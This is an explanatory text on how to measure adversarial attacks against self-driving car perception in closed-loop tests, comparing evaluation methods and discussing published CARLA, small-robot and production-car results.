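A full driving test is a closed loop, in which each action changes what the sensors record next. This breaks the frame-by-frame pairing that works so well for stored images. If $s_t$ is the state of the scene, $f$ the perception system and $\pi$ the planner, the car's action is

$$a_t=\pi\big(f(s_t)\big),$$

and the next state depends on $s_t$ and $a_t$. The clean and attacked runs match, apart from the manipulation, until the first moment at which their actions differ. After that the two cars are in different places, and other drivers react to them differently.

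Suppose an attack makes a car stop for a phantom obstacle 10 seconds into a one-minute drive. For the remaining 50 seconds, its camera records the same empty stretch of road, while an unattacked car drives past 30 pedestrians and fails to detect two. A frame-by-frame count would show fewer missed pedestrians under attack. Matching the frames by position instead of time does not fix this, because the traffic will have changed by the time the second car reaches the same place.

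Testers can choose among several substitutes:

| Method | What stays matched | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair whole runs | The starting state and random seed | Collisions, violations and progress | Does not show which error caused the outcome |
| Replay a recorded drive | Every frame | Errors in perception | The car cannot act on its errors |
| Replan among frozen traffic | The movements of other road users | Whether errors lead the car into a collision | Nobody else reacts |
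| Branch from a saved state | Everything up to the branch | The outcome of one encounter | Leaves out anything the attack did earlier |

Pairing whole runs is the right choice for a claim about harm. Using the same seed does not keep the traffic identical after the runs diverge, but the comparison doesn't require this, because each pair begins from the same situation and the tester compares only the final outcomes.

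Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) used the frozen-traffic method in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*. They recorded the other vehicles' movements once, then let the test car replan each time they changed its perception errors. This was faster than a full simulation. The results differed very little because the other vehicles in their scenarios hardly interacted with the test car. The method would be a poor choice where vehicles react to each other more, such as in a merge on a busy motorway.

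To branch, the tester runs the simulation normally until just before any sensor could pick up the manipulation, then saves its state. The saved state has to include the tracker's memory and the controller's internal values as well as the cars' positions. The tester can then run ten clean and ten attacked continuations with different seeds. The tester can also remove the attack partway through a continuation to find the point after which the car no longer recovers.

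Replay and closed-loop tests work well together. Replay shows which detections the attack removed, and closed-loop runs show whether losing them matters.

### Driving scores in CARLA

Sahu and colleagues scored whole runs for this reason. They note that a slight change in one control action can alter the rest of the drive. In their AD² experiments, the two driving systems failed badly in some runs even though the LiDAR and other sensors kept working normally.

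The driving score uses penalty factors of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for another vehicle, 0.65 for a fixed object, 0.7 for running a red light and 0.8 for running a stop sign. This single score hides details that are visible in a few of the runs. The ghost-object attack makes small pixel changes meant to cause false detections.

| System | Attack on the cameras | Score | Route completed | Collisions | Red lights run |
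|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser | None | 100 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Transfuser | Blur in every frame | 0.13 | 64.8% | 11 | 3 |
| Transfuser | Strong interference in every frame | 0.26 | 0.26% | 0 | 0 |
| Interfuser | None | 74.24 | 74.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Interfuser | Ghost objects, smaller changes, every frame | 70 | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Interfuser | Ghost objects, larger changes, every fourth frame | 35 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

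Two of the Transfuser runs score almost zero, though in one the car drove most of the route and hit something 11 times, while in the other it moved about 3 metres and hit nothing. Interfuser's score falls only from 74.24 to 70 under the weaker ghost-object attack, because finishing the route makes up for running a red light. All six of its runs with ghost objects include at least one collision or red-light offence, while its clean run has none.

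The weights are also a value judgement. Running two red lights multiplies the score by 0.49, a slightly larger penalty than for hitting a pedestrian. A tester should report collisions, offences and distance completed separately, and give the combined score only as an extra.

With one run per setting, the smaller differences may be due to chance. For Transfuser, the weaker ghost-object attack on every fourth frame gave a score of 1.1 and the stronger one gave 21.6, although the paper says the attack works better as the changes grow.

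### Small vehicles and production cars

Nguyen and colleagues tested robot vehicles driving in a real closed loop, but they measured steering, not lane departures or collisions. Steering deviation averaged 0.02 with no attack, 0.20 when they added noise to the camera images and 0.34 when they replaced the images with synthetic ones.

These values don't measure how far the car left its path. A steering deviation that alternates between left and right may keep the car near the middle of the lane, while a steady one of the same size takes it off the track. The pairing problem also applies here, because once an attack has pushed the car to the left, the correct response is to steer right, and the measure counts that correction as further deviation.

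Dropping camera frames cut the frame rate by about 75% but changed steering by only 0.08. It would be risky to apply this result to a road, because a car moves 20 cm between images at 1.5 metres per second and 7.5 frames per second, but would move 1.8 metres at 30 mph. In about 2% of the trials, dropped frames also triggered emergency safety protocols that took over control. A tester should count such interventions as separate outcomes, since a vehicle that has stopped in the middle of a road may still show steady steering.

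Wang and colleagues call measuring commercial systems such as Tesla's an important next step. In a production car, the tester usually sees only the dashboard display and the car's movements. A speed limit on the display may come from the camera, a stored map or a sign that the car recognised earlier. A test of sign recognition therefore needs passes with the sign covered, as well as clean and attacked passes. If the display shows the right limit with the sign covered, a correct reading under attack is not evidence that the camera resisted the attack. Between passes, the tester also has to reset whatever the car remembers or move to a new location.

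### Crashes in the clean runs

A closed-loop test should count collisions and violations in the clean runs exactly as it does in the attacked ones. Suppose a simulated car starts from 200 different states, once clean and once with a phantom obstacle projected onto the road:

| | Collision under attack | No collision under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Collision when clean | 1 | 7 |
| No collision when clean | 5 | 187 |

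A test that records only collisions can miss an attack's main effect and make the car appear safer. For example, collisions might fall from 8 in the clean runs to 6 in the attacked runs because the attack prevented 7 and caused 5 new ones. It may have prevented those 7 only by stopping the car before it reached the danger. If the car also stopped for no reason in 120 attacked runs and 3 clean ones, the unnecessary stops are the main effect.

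Collisions are rare, so it helps to record graded outcomes such as the smallest distance to another road user, the hardest braking, and the speed at the stop line.

### Good perception scores and a collision

Perception errors can also be small by every usual measure and still cause a crash. Sadeghi and colleagues searched for the smallest such errors in CARLA by giving a planner the true positions of the other cars and then altering them. They first found which car had to go undetected, and for how long, to cause a crash. They then restored as many of the missing detections as they could, with small position errors added, while still causing the crash.

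The last column shows the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines mean average precision with errors in each box's position and direction.

| Scenario | Detections missed | Average position error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across traffic | 1 of 384 | 12 cm | 0.95 |
| Overtaking a stationary car | 2 of 341 | 21 cm | 0.94 |
| Right turn | 6 of 813 | 14 cm | 0.96 |
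| Following another car | 63 of 473 | 55 cm | 0.78 |

Most of these sequences score higher than 99% of the results that BEVFusion, a strong detector using cameras and LiDAR, achieves on real driving data. They cause collisions because the errors affect a critical car just as the test car gets close to it. An average over all cars and frames gives those moments almost no weight.

The researchers had tuned the system until it had no collisions in 100 random samples of typical detector errors per scenario. However, 100 trials without a collision are consistent with a collision rate of up to 3%. The dangerous sequences may be much rarer than that, since small random changes to them usually prevented the crash. Sadeghi and colleagues also inserted the errors directly into the planner's input, so they did not show that a patch or a laser could produce them. Their result is still a good reason to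 search for harmful errors in closed loop instead of relying on a high perception score.

Detection scores also don't measure delay. SlowTrack, one of the attacks in the taxonomy by Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, adds false boxes that slow down detection and tracking, and its reported success rate at causing vehicle crashes is 95%. A replay that waits for each frame to finish would not show this delay, so the test has to run at the speed of the real system and log when each result reaches the planner.
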